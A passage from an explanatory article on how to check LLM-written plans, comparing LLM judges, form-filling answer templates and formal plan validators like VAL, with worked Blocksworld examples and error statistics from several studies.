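Models trained to verify plans can also fail on longer ones. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), these models kept working on longer plans in some versions of a domain but got worse in others, depending on the rules for how actions change facts.

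Some plans have no impossible steps but still miss the goal, and how often this happens depends on the model. In a domain where satellites turn and take pictures, Armony and colleagues found that 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable but only 39% succeeded, so about 95% of its invalid plans ran to the end without reaching the goal. By contrast, 83% of Gemma 4 26B's plans contained an impossible action. A judge that spots impossible actions but often overlooks unmet goals would overestimate GPT 6 Sol's success rate.

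The prompt format may explain part of this. Across all models, 57% of the satellite plans succeeded when the prompt used PDDL, but only 3% did when it used plain English without an example.

#### Incomplete lists

Some planning questions, including many in ActionReasoningBench, ask for every possible action or every true fact. After the hand unstacks B from A, it can put B down or stack it on A, C or D. The answer "put B down, or stack it on C or D" sounds complete, because nobody would want to put B back on A. A judge without a reference has to work out the full list to notice the omission. A judge with a reference still has to check the answer for every item, and GPT-4 Turbo failed to catch most of the incomplete answers in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test.

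#### Longer plans than necessary

If the hand first picks up D and puts it back, the plan takes six steps instead of four. The six-step plan is a correct answer to "find a plan" but not to "find the shortest plan". Simulating it shows that it works, but not that a shorter one exists.

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) therefore checks validity and length separately, using a planning program to find the shortest length. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any valid plan unless the task requires the best possible cost. A judge can make the same comparison by counting steps if its reference is optimal.

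A reference plan may not be optimal. In one example by Armony and colleagues, the plan chosen for comparison unstacks a block, puts it straight back, and then reaches the goal in two more steps. A judge that used this plan as a checklist would fail the two-step solution for leaving out half the steps. In their tasks with costs, Sun and colleagues guard against this by telling the judge to accept a working plan that is shorter or lower-cost than the reference.

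#### Tasks with no solution

If a goal requires A to be on C and C to be on A at the same time, no plan can reach it. There can be no reference plan, and the correct answer is that the goal is impossible. A judge set up to look for a plan may score a fluent attempt above a correct refusal.

Sun and colleagues made 400 impossible tasks by adding contradictory requirements, leaving out information, or removing images or a tool. For each kind of obstacle, they gave the judge a separate prompt that stated what was missing and that a refusal was correct. The judge therefore didn't have to discover that a task was impossible, while the tested models did and often failed. When a necessary tool was missing, GPT-5 refused 75% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16%, and Qwen3-VL-30B refused 2%.

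Refusing a task that has a solution is a different error from writing a bad plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) counts the two separately, but a judge limited to pass or fail marks both as fails.

### GPT-4 against a validator

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the most detailed test of a model as a plan checker, though the test is now dated. GPT-4 received the rules of Blocksworld in English, a starting state, a goal and a plan, but no reference answer. It had to say whether the plan was valid. If the plan was invalid, GPT-4 also had to name either the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions or the part of the goal that the plan missed. VAL, a standard plan validator, supplied the correct answers.

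For each of 100 problems, the researchers tested a correct plan, a plan with an impossible action, an executable plan that missed the goal, a random plan, and a plan by GPT-4 itself.

| Plans | Number | Right verdict | Right type of fault | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 78 | – | – |
| Impossible action | 100 | 70 | 63 | 8 |
| Misses the goal | 100 | 98 | 12 | 12 |
| Random | 100 | 100 | 94 | 2 |
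| GPT-4's own, correct | 55 | 53 | – | – |
| GPT-4's own, impossible action | 40 | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4's own, misses the goal | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 427 of the 500 plans, or 85%. It wrongly failed 24 of the 155 correct plans and wrongly passed 49 of the 345 incorrect ones. The paper's main table puts the share of right verdicts at 71.8%, which doesn't match the error counts beside it.

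GPT-4's explanations were much worse than its verdicts. It rejected 296 bad plans but explained the fault correctly for only 24 of them. It rejected 98 of the 100 plans that missed the goal, but misidentified the type of fault in 86 of those. Stechly and colleagues report that GPT-4 often hallucinated whether preconditions were met. These errors still lead to a correct verdict when the plan is bad, and they probably also explain why GPT-4 rejected 22 of the 100 correct plans.

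The types of plan in a validation sample therefore strongly affect how accurate a judge appears. GPT-4 passed none of the random plans but 17 of the 45 bad plans it had written itself. If the only bad plans in the sample had been random, GPT-4 would have appeared to catch every error. Its own bad plans are more like the near-copy in the example, and they are the kind a judge mostly has to check.

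Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but replaces the familiar words, so that a precondition might require "the pain object" to be true. GPT-4 rejected all 100 of its own plans there, which put it in agreement with VAL on 97 of them because only three were good. On the separate set of 100 correct plans, it passed three.

Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made it stricter in ordinary Blocksworld. It then accepted only 26 of the 345 bad plans but also rejected 37 of the 155 correct ones.

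Asking a judge what type of fault it found is an easy way to learn more from it. A prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model conclude that the plan is correct, that it is wrong, or that it doesn't reach the goal. Comparing those labels with a validator's would reveal some cases where the judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

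### Reasoning models

Early reasoning models were only modestly better at checking plans. Plan validation was the hardest of seven tasks in *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions about actions and plans. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o got 52.5% of the validation items right and OpenAI's o1-preview got 63.1%, although o1-preview averaged 87.3% across all seven tasks.

Later models are far better. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), the model translated each plan into a formal description, and a program then gave the verdict. GPT-5 reached 95.9% accuracy in verifying plans this way, and GPT-4o about 52%. Because the program gave the verdicts, these figures mostly measure how well the models translate. In some cases GPT-5's description passed the check without fully reflecting the plan.

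There is also indirect evidence from how well models write plans. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 4% of Mystery Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. La Malfa and colleagues report 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on problems of this kind. A model that can write correct plans when the names are unfamiliar can evidently follow the rules, so it should be able to check a short plan too. GPT-4's error rates very likely no longer apply to the best models for puzzles of this size.

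None of these studies repeats the test of five kinds of plan with a reasoning model, so nobody has shown that the explanations have improved as much as the verdicts. For plans in ordinary language, with tools instead of blocks, Sun and colleagues' labels are better evidence. Even with a reference, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 14% of the bad plans. Newer models probably do better, but that rate is too high to assume the problem has gone away.

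### The same plans graded three times

La Malfa and colleagues tested whether a judge gives the same plans the same score each time. GPT-5.4 wrote plans both alone and as part of a system of agents, in which it translates the problem into PDDL and a planning program solves it. GPT-5-mini, given the ground-truth plans, then graded each set of results three times. The table shows the average success rates from the main experiment and the gap between the highest and lowest scores across the three gradings.

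| Task | GPT-5.4 alone: score | Gap | With agents: score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 6.0 | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 10.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 6.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 7.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 5.2 | 85.3% | 2.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 12.0 | 81.3% | 8.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 2.0 | 3.3% | 6.0 |

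The first four tasks come from PlanBench, a set of classic planning problems, and the other three from Natural Plan. The gap averages about 7 points for GPT-5.4 alone and 4 points with the agents. In meeting planning, GPT-5.4 alone scored 4 points higher than the system with agents, but regrading the same plans could change either score by more than 4 points.

An average gap of 7 points between three gradings suggests that GPT-5-mini's verdicts on many plans could have gone either way, even though it was given the answer. The gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, or two plans out of 50. For random variation alone to produce that, GPT-5-mini would have to pass or fail about 16 of the 50 plans at random, with equal odds. This is a rough estimate that assumes 50 plans per grading and independent verdicts. The gap also leaves out some changes, because a plan that goes from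 pass to fail cancels one that goes from fail to pass.

Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging several gradings. Averaging three would reduce a standard deviation of 4 points to about 2.3. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time.

GPT-5.4's low PlanBench scores may reflect such errors. Alone, it averaged 28% on the four tasks, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% (with GPT-5-mini grading its own plans). GPT-5.4 may have planned badly, or the judge may have failed valid plans because they differed from the ground truth. These problems have formal definitions, so a validator could show which explanation is right.

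### Does the judge have to be the better planner?

La Malfa and colleagues warn that unless a judge has proved better than the model it judges, it may be unable to solve the task, and so unable to tell whether a solution is right. This argument is strong when the judge has no reference answer but weaker when it has one, as GPT-5-mini did in their experiments.

If the candidate follows the reference, the judge only has to compare the two. If the candidate stacks B on D instead, the judge has to check that the hand holds B, that D is clear, and that no later step needs D to be clear. The judge must track the blocks carefully but doesn't have to search for a plan. Stechly and colleagues doubt that checking is necessarily easier than planning for a language model, and GPT-4's results give some support for that doubt.

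Sun and colleagues also tested four of their judges as planners on the benchmark, so their data allow a comparison of planning and judging. All four had the reference answer when they judged.

| Model | Share of its own complete plans that passed | Agreement with people as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 75.1% |

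The best planner of the four models wasn't the best judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned almost as well as Gemini 3 Pro but judged only slightly better than Qwen3-VL-235B, a far weaker planner. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that planning ability is a poor substitute for measuring how well a model judges. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) likewise reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities, based on a benchmark where validating a plan is one of eight tasks.

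GPT-5-mini also passed between 96.8% and 99.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's plans on the PlanBench tasks, although its own plans scored only 77% on average. It therefore wrongly failed at most about 3% of Gemini's plans on any of these tasks. It failed most of GPT-5.4's plans, so it wasn't passing everything. A weaker planner can thus recognise a stronger model's correct plans, at least when it has the ground truth.

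But a reference doesn't make every judge good enough. Even with a reference, Qwen3-VL-235B rejected 22% of the correct plans and agreed with people less often than Gemini 3 Pro did without one. On Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions, a small judge with a good reference did better than a larger judge without one. This is probably because a finance answer often comes down to one number, while a plan that differs from its reference still has to be checked step by step.

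### Fifty-four valid alternatives

Sun and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a judge can accept plans unlike the reference. They labelled 54 plans as correct but taking a different route from the reference, and 213 as correct and following it. The table shows how many of each the judges passed.

| Judge | Different from the reference | Following the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 of 54 (92.6%) | 209 of 213 (98.1%) |
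| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 of 54 (94.4%) | 204 of 213 (95.8%) |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 192 of 213 (90.1%) |

Gemini 3 Pro's result has a 95% interval of about 82% to 97%. The model rejected a larger share of the plans that took a different approach from the reference, but it rejected only four plans in each group, so the difference could be chance. GPT-5 did better on these plans than on the others. None of the three judges treated a departure from the reference as an error in itself.

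The instructions probably explain much of this success, because the prompt for complete plans tells the judge to check for "solvability" rather than "similarity". A judge told only to compare the two texts could reasonably fail all 54.

The two groups may also be easier than average. They contain 267 plans, but people accepted about 413 of the 720 in the full set. If the 267 are part of that set, GPT-5 rejected about 21% of the remaining correct plans and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 19%, much more than in either group. Gemini 3 Pro rejected about 3% of them.

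All 54 plans are valid, so this test measures only false fails. A judge that passed everything would score 54 out of 54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 51 of the 54 valid alternatives, but it also passed 114 of the 307 bad plans in the full set.

A fairer test would pair each valid plan that differs from the reference with an invalid plan that closely resembles it, and count the pair as correct only if the judge passes the valid plan and fails the invalid one. In the blocks world, a script could make the invalid plans by swapping two steps of the reference and keeping only the results that a validator rejects. A judge would score zero if it passed every plan, failed every plan, or went only by similarity to the reference.

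## Letting a program make the final comparison

Every LLM judge described so far both reads the candidate answer and decides whether it is right. Ordinary code can make the decision instead, and for plans a validator can sometimes replace the judge altogether. The three designs leave different amounts of work to the model:

| Design | What the model does | What the program does | What people must supply |
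|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives the verdict | Reads the answer, compares it and decides | Nothing | A reference answer |
| Judge fills in a form | Copies facts from the answer into slots | Compares the slots with stored values | A form and the correct values |
| Plan validator | Nothing, or translates the plan into formal actions | Simulates the plan and checks the goal | A formal domain, a starting state and a goal |

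### Filling in a form

Karenina's *Answer Templates*, part of the documentation for a benchmarking framework, explains the form-filling design. A form has one or more fields, each with a name, a type (such as a whole number or a list), a description of what to look for, the correct value and a comparison rule. The judge receives the candidate answer and the names, types and descriptions, but not the correct values or the rules. After the judge fills in the form, code compares each entry with the correct value using that field's rule. By default, the answer passes only if every field matches.

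Take the world with four blocks, where A, C and D are on the table and B is on A. The hand unstacks B from A, and the question asks which blocks are clear. One field is enough:

| Part of the field | Content | Visible to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Name and type | `clear_blocks`, a list of letters from A to D | Yes |
| Description | The blocks that the response says are clear. Leave out any block it doesn't call clear. | Yes |
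| Correct value | {A, C, D} | No |
| Comparison rule | The two sets must be equal | No |

Sets have no order, so the code ignores the order in which an answer lists the blocks. It can also report exactly what is wrong:

| Candidate answer | Filled slot | Missing | Extra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "D and C are clear, and so is A now that B is gone." | D, C, A | – | – | Pass |
| "C and D." | C, D | A | – | Fail |
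| "All four blocks are clear." | A, B, C, D | – | B | Fail |

The rule has to require the two sets to be equal. If it only checked that A, C and D were all in the answer, an answer of "all four blocks" would pass.

This design removes errors of comparison. A set comparison catches missing items that a judge can overlook, and a program applies numerical tolerances exactly. In one of Karenina's examples, the correct body temperature is 37.0 °C with a tolerance of 0.5, so 37.5 always passes and 38.0 always fails.

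A wrong reference still leads to wrong verdicts, but the mistake is easier to fix. Researchers who find an error in the rules behind 400 templated references can recompute the correct values and regrade all the stored forms without running the judge again.

### What can still go wrong in the form

The judge can put the wrong value in a slot. In another of Karenina's examples, the question is how many pairs of chromosomes a human cell has, and the response mentions 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs. If the judge writes 46, the code fails the response. The documentation describes this as correctly flagging a mismatch, but the response was right, so this would be a false fail.

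The judge can also fill in part of an answer that the candidate left out. A later version of the same field instructs the judge to extract 23 if the response gives the total count of 46. This reveals the correct value to the judge, and "humans have 46 chromosomes" would pass without stating the number of pairs. A safer description asks only for the number of pairs stated in the response and lets the judge leave the slot empty if there is none.

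The line between copying an answer into the form and solving the problem isn't always clear. If a candidate writes "everything except the block in the hand", the judge has to work out which blocks exist and which one the hand is holding. Whoever writes the form should decide whether such an answer counts and, if it does, give the judge the question.

Yes-or-no slots leave even more of the decision to the judge. In one of Karenina's fields, the judge marks whether the response identifies TP53 as the single most commonly mutated gene in human cancers. This handles synonyms such as "p53" well, but the field's description reveals the expected answer, and the judge decides whether the response matches it. The documentation acknowledges both points. If a form's only slot were "the response is correct", the judge would make the whole decision, as in ordinary LLM judging.

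A form also leaves out any claim it has no slot for. If the candidate lists A, C and D and falsely adds that the hand is empty, the error does not affect the verdict.

Long forms tend to produce false fails. The complete answer about block b7 in ActionReasoningBench has eighteen statements. Suppose a form has a yes-or-no slot for each, and the judge fills each slot correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It then gets the whole form right only 83% of the time, so about 17% of correct answers fail. An answer with one false statement passes less than 1% of the time, because the judge would have to misread that statement and no other. Such answers would pass more often if the judge tends to "correct" false statements as it copies them. Researchers can check for this by having people fill in the same forms for a sample of answers and comparing their entries with the judge's slot by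 slot.

### How VAL checks a plan

Stechly and colleagues used a validator called VAL to check GPT-4's verdicts. VAL needs a domain file that defines the actions, a problem file with the starting state and the goal, and the plan. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. For each action, it checks the preconditions against the list. If they all hold, it updates the list with the action's effects and moves on. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

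In the near-copy from the four-block example, the first action, `(unstack b a)`, succeeds. It adds `(holding b)` and `(clear a)` to the list and removes `(handempty)`. The next action, `(pick-up a)`, requires A to be on the table and clear, and the hand to be empty. The hand is not empty, so the plan is invalid. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, VAL reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, which is the explanation that GPT-4 usually got wrong.

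The check is fast even for long plans, because it goes through the actions only once. Proving that no shorter plan exists is far harder. *LEXICON*, a planning benchmark by Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), avoids proving this for each answer. It uses a planning program to find the length of the shortest plan when it generates the problem, so the verifier only has to compare lengths.

### Translation is a decision too

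A validator can't read "set B aside and grab A" until something converts it to `(put-down b)` and `(pick-up a)`. *Testing the Planning Claims* simplifies this step by asking models for one formal action per line. A parser reads the lines, with a fallback for short instructions in English. A plan that names a nonexistent object counts as malformed and fails. Only 1.3% of the plans for solvable tasks were malformed, so this strict policy had little effect on the scores.

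Mantenoglou and colleagues are more forgiving. If an action doesn't follow the required format, their verifier replaces it with the closest action in the domain by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or change. This is sensible for typing errors, since `pickup a` almost certainly means `pick-up a`. But the closest action isn't always the intended one, and several actions may be equally close.

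Suppose a model writes the alternative plan from the four-block example but leaves out where B should go, so that the second step is just `stack b`. Six actions that stack one block on another are equally close, each two characters away:

| Replacement | What happens next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `stack b a` | B is back on A, so the hand can't pick up A | Fail |
| `stack b c` | C is no longer clear, so A can't go on it | Fail |
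| `stack b d` | The hand picks up A and stacks it on C | Pass |
| `stack a b`, `stack c b` or `stack d b` | Impossible, because the hand holds B and not the block to be stacked | Fail |

The validator's verdict is exact in each case, but it depends on how the program breaks the tie. Researchers can show how much this matters by reporting how many actions the translation changed and the success rate with and without those changes.

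Using a language model as the translator brings back the errors of form-filling. A model that has learned the rules of Blocksworld could correct the order of the near-copy's steps, and the validator would then approve a plan the candidate didn't write.

Formal checking is worth the trouble because faults can be subtle. Problems in *LEXICON* include constraints on how an agent reaches its goal. In one, the agent must reach a red ball while a green door stays locked. It must also move a purple box to a certain room. These constraints lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14. OpenAI's o3 began its plan by picking up the box without facing it, and DeepSeek's R1 ignored the requirement about the box. Both models are old now, but a judge that checked only for a sensible route to the ball could still miss either fault.

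### The case for validators, and tasks without formal rules

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers who use language models for planning should adopt the standards of the older planning field, such as checking plans with a deterministic validator. Traditional planning algorithms are generally *sound*, meaning any plan they return is guaranteed to be correct, apart from bugs. A language model offers no such guarantee, so a sound validator needs to check its plans.

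They also want the validator to be separate from the code written for a particular task, because that code may omit a basic check, such as whether the plan uses only allowed actions. They report that this has happened in published work.

Katz and colleagues accept that LLM judges have become common for some kinds of question answering, but call them unreliable for planning problems, citing ActionReasoningBench as an example without giving error rates in that passage. The criticism is fair for plans, since Gemini 3 Pro passed 14% of the bad plans in Sun and colleagues' sample even when it had a reference. It is less convincing for ActionReasoningBench, where the judge only has to compare two texts. But because the judge is only comparing texts, most of the benchmark's free-text questions would suit a form with slots, and code could do the comparison.

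Many everyday tasks, however, have no formal model. In one task from the Agent Planning Benchmark, the agent must work out the bill at a beachside restaurant from photographs of the table and the menu. It has to count the beers, find the price, add a service charge and tax, check for discounts and split the total three ways. Sun and colleagues say that their benchmark defines no preconditions or effects, so VAL has nothing to check such a plan against.

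Katz and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that such tasks fall outside standard planning until someone formalizes them, and that researchers should find a well-defined version in which correctness can be checked. This is good advice for people studying planning ability, who can choose their tasks, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an agent can split a restaurant bill. *Testing the Planning Claims* acknowledges that it gives up realism for an explicit model of every action.

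A language model could write the formal model, but its output would then need checking. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini turn plain-language descriptions into PDDL problems. They found that a problem can be readable and solvable, with a plan that passes VAL, and still have the wrong starting state or goal. If the description calls for A on C and the model writes `(on c a)`, a planner will put C on A and VAL will confirm that the plan works. To catch such errors, they added an LLM critic that compares the description with the formal problem, so the final check again depended on a model's judgement.

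Translation in the other direction can go wrong too. Katz and colleagues mention an early version of a benchmark in which the action `get-pop`, which meant getting a soda in a domain about watching films, became "get population of an object".

For everyday tasks, a better compromise is to let code check whatever has a definite rule. A script can confirm that every tool in a plan exists, that each call has the required inputs, and that an earlier step produces any value a later step needs. The judge then decides only the rest, such as whether the plan does what the user wanted. Sun and colleagues use a script to reject non-existent tools when they build their benchmark. But when they grade a model's next steps, they have the LLM judge compare tool names, even though their rule requires an exact match, which string comparison would check without error.

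### Testing a judge with planted errors

When a judge still gives the verdict, researchers can plant errors in correct answers and measure which ones it misses. They know what is wrong with each altered answer, so they can calculate specificity separately for each type of error.

Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, tested a judge in roughly this way. Their system trains agents on simulated tools, such as a flight-booking service played by a language model. The judge reads the tool's specification, a call to the tool and the simulated response, and decides whether the response is right. The test included six kinds of case:

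| Call to the tool | Response that the judge should fail | Response that the judge should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formed, such as a missing value | The tool mishandles it | The tool handles it correctly |
| Well formed, but breaks a documented rule | The tool mishandles it | The tool handles it correctly |
| Correct | The tool gives a wrong response | The tool gives a right response |

The first two cases in the last column are clever because the call is faulty but the response is right, so a judge that rejects anything containing a mistake will get them wrong. A planning test could include similar cases, such as a correct statement that a task is impossible, or a valid plan with a pointless detour.

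The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%, and Castellani and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0%. They don't define a false positive. If it means accepting a wrong response, then in all 18 errors the judge rejected a correct one. This is the likelier reading, because they describe nine of the errors as overly strict.

If a false positive instead means rejecting a correct response, the rate can be 0% only if Castellani and colleagues excluded those nine errors. They might have, since they don't consider them genuine mistakes. The remaining nine errors would then all be false passes, and the judge would look much worse.

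The difference is large because 498 of the 698 cases were ordinary simulated responses, and about 98% of those were right. Only about ten were wrong, and six of the nine remaining errors were among these 498 cases. On the less likely reading, the judge missed more than half of the wrong responses in this group, even though its accuracy was the same 97%. Reporting the four counts would have shown which reading is right.

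The judge made three errors on the other 200 cases, which were deliberate tests. Castellani and colleagues generated two or three examples of each failure for every success, so about 130 to 150 of the 200 should have been wrong responses. They had also refined the judge on handmade examples until it reliably caught each type of error, so the result probably overstates its accuracy somewhat. A fairer test would include types of error that were not used in writing the prompt.

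#### Planting errors in plans

In the blocks world, a script can make the altered plans and VAL can label them. The reference plan for the four-block problem is to unstack B from A, put down B, pick up A, and stack A on C. These are all the plans that result from deleting one step or swapping two neighbouring steps:

| Change | What VAL finds |
|---|---|
| Delete "unstack B from A" | Step 1 fails: the hand doesn't hold B |
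| Delete "put down B" | Step 2 fails: the hand isn't empty |
| Delete "pick up A" | Step 3 fails: the hand doesn't hold A |
| Delete "stack A on C" | Every step works, but the goal isn't reached |
| Swap steps 1 and 2 | Step 1 fails: the hand doesn't hold B |
| Swap steps 2 and 3 | Step 2 fails: the hand isn't empty |
| Swap steps 3 and 4 | Step 3 fails: the hand doesn't hold A |

All seven happen to be invalid, but in longer plans some changes are harmless, and the script should discard those or use them as correct answers. It should also record only the first failure. As *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* points out, the state is undefined after an impossible action, so later errors are consequences of the first one.

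For questions that ask for a list, the script can drop one item from the reference, turning "A, C and D are clear" into "C and D are clear". The test also needs unaltered answers, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score. A hundred altered answers of each type is reasonable. If the judge rejects all 100, its specificity for that type is very likely at least 96%.

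The results for different types of failure shouldn't simply be averaged, because a judge's specificity depends on how common each type is. Suppose a judge catches 80% of plans with a broken precondition and 98% of plans that miss the goal. With equal numbers of each, its specificity is 89%. But in *Testing the Planning Claims*, 89% of the failed plans contained an impossible action, and with that mix the judge would catch only about 82% of failed plans. About 95% of GPT 6 Sol's invalid plans for the satellite domain ran to the end without reaching the goal, and with that mix the same judge would catch 97% of invalid plans.

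Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make, so the test can't replace a labelled sample of real answers. But the test works without a validator. In a plan for the restaurant bill, a researcher can delete the step that reads the prices from the menu, have a second person confirm that no other step supplies them, and check whether the judge detects the omission.
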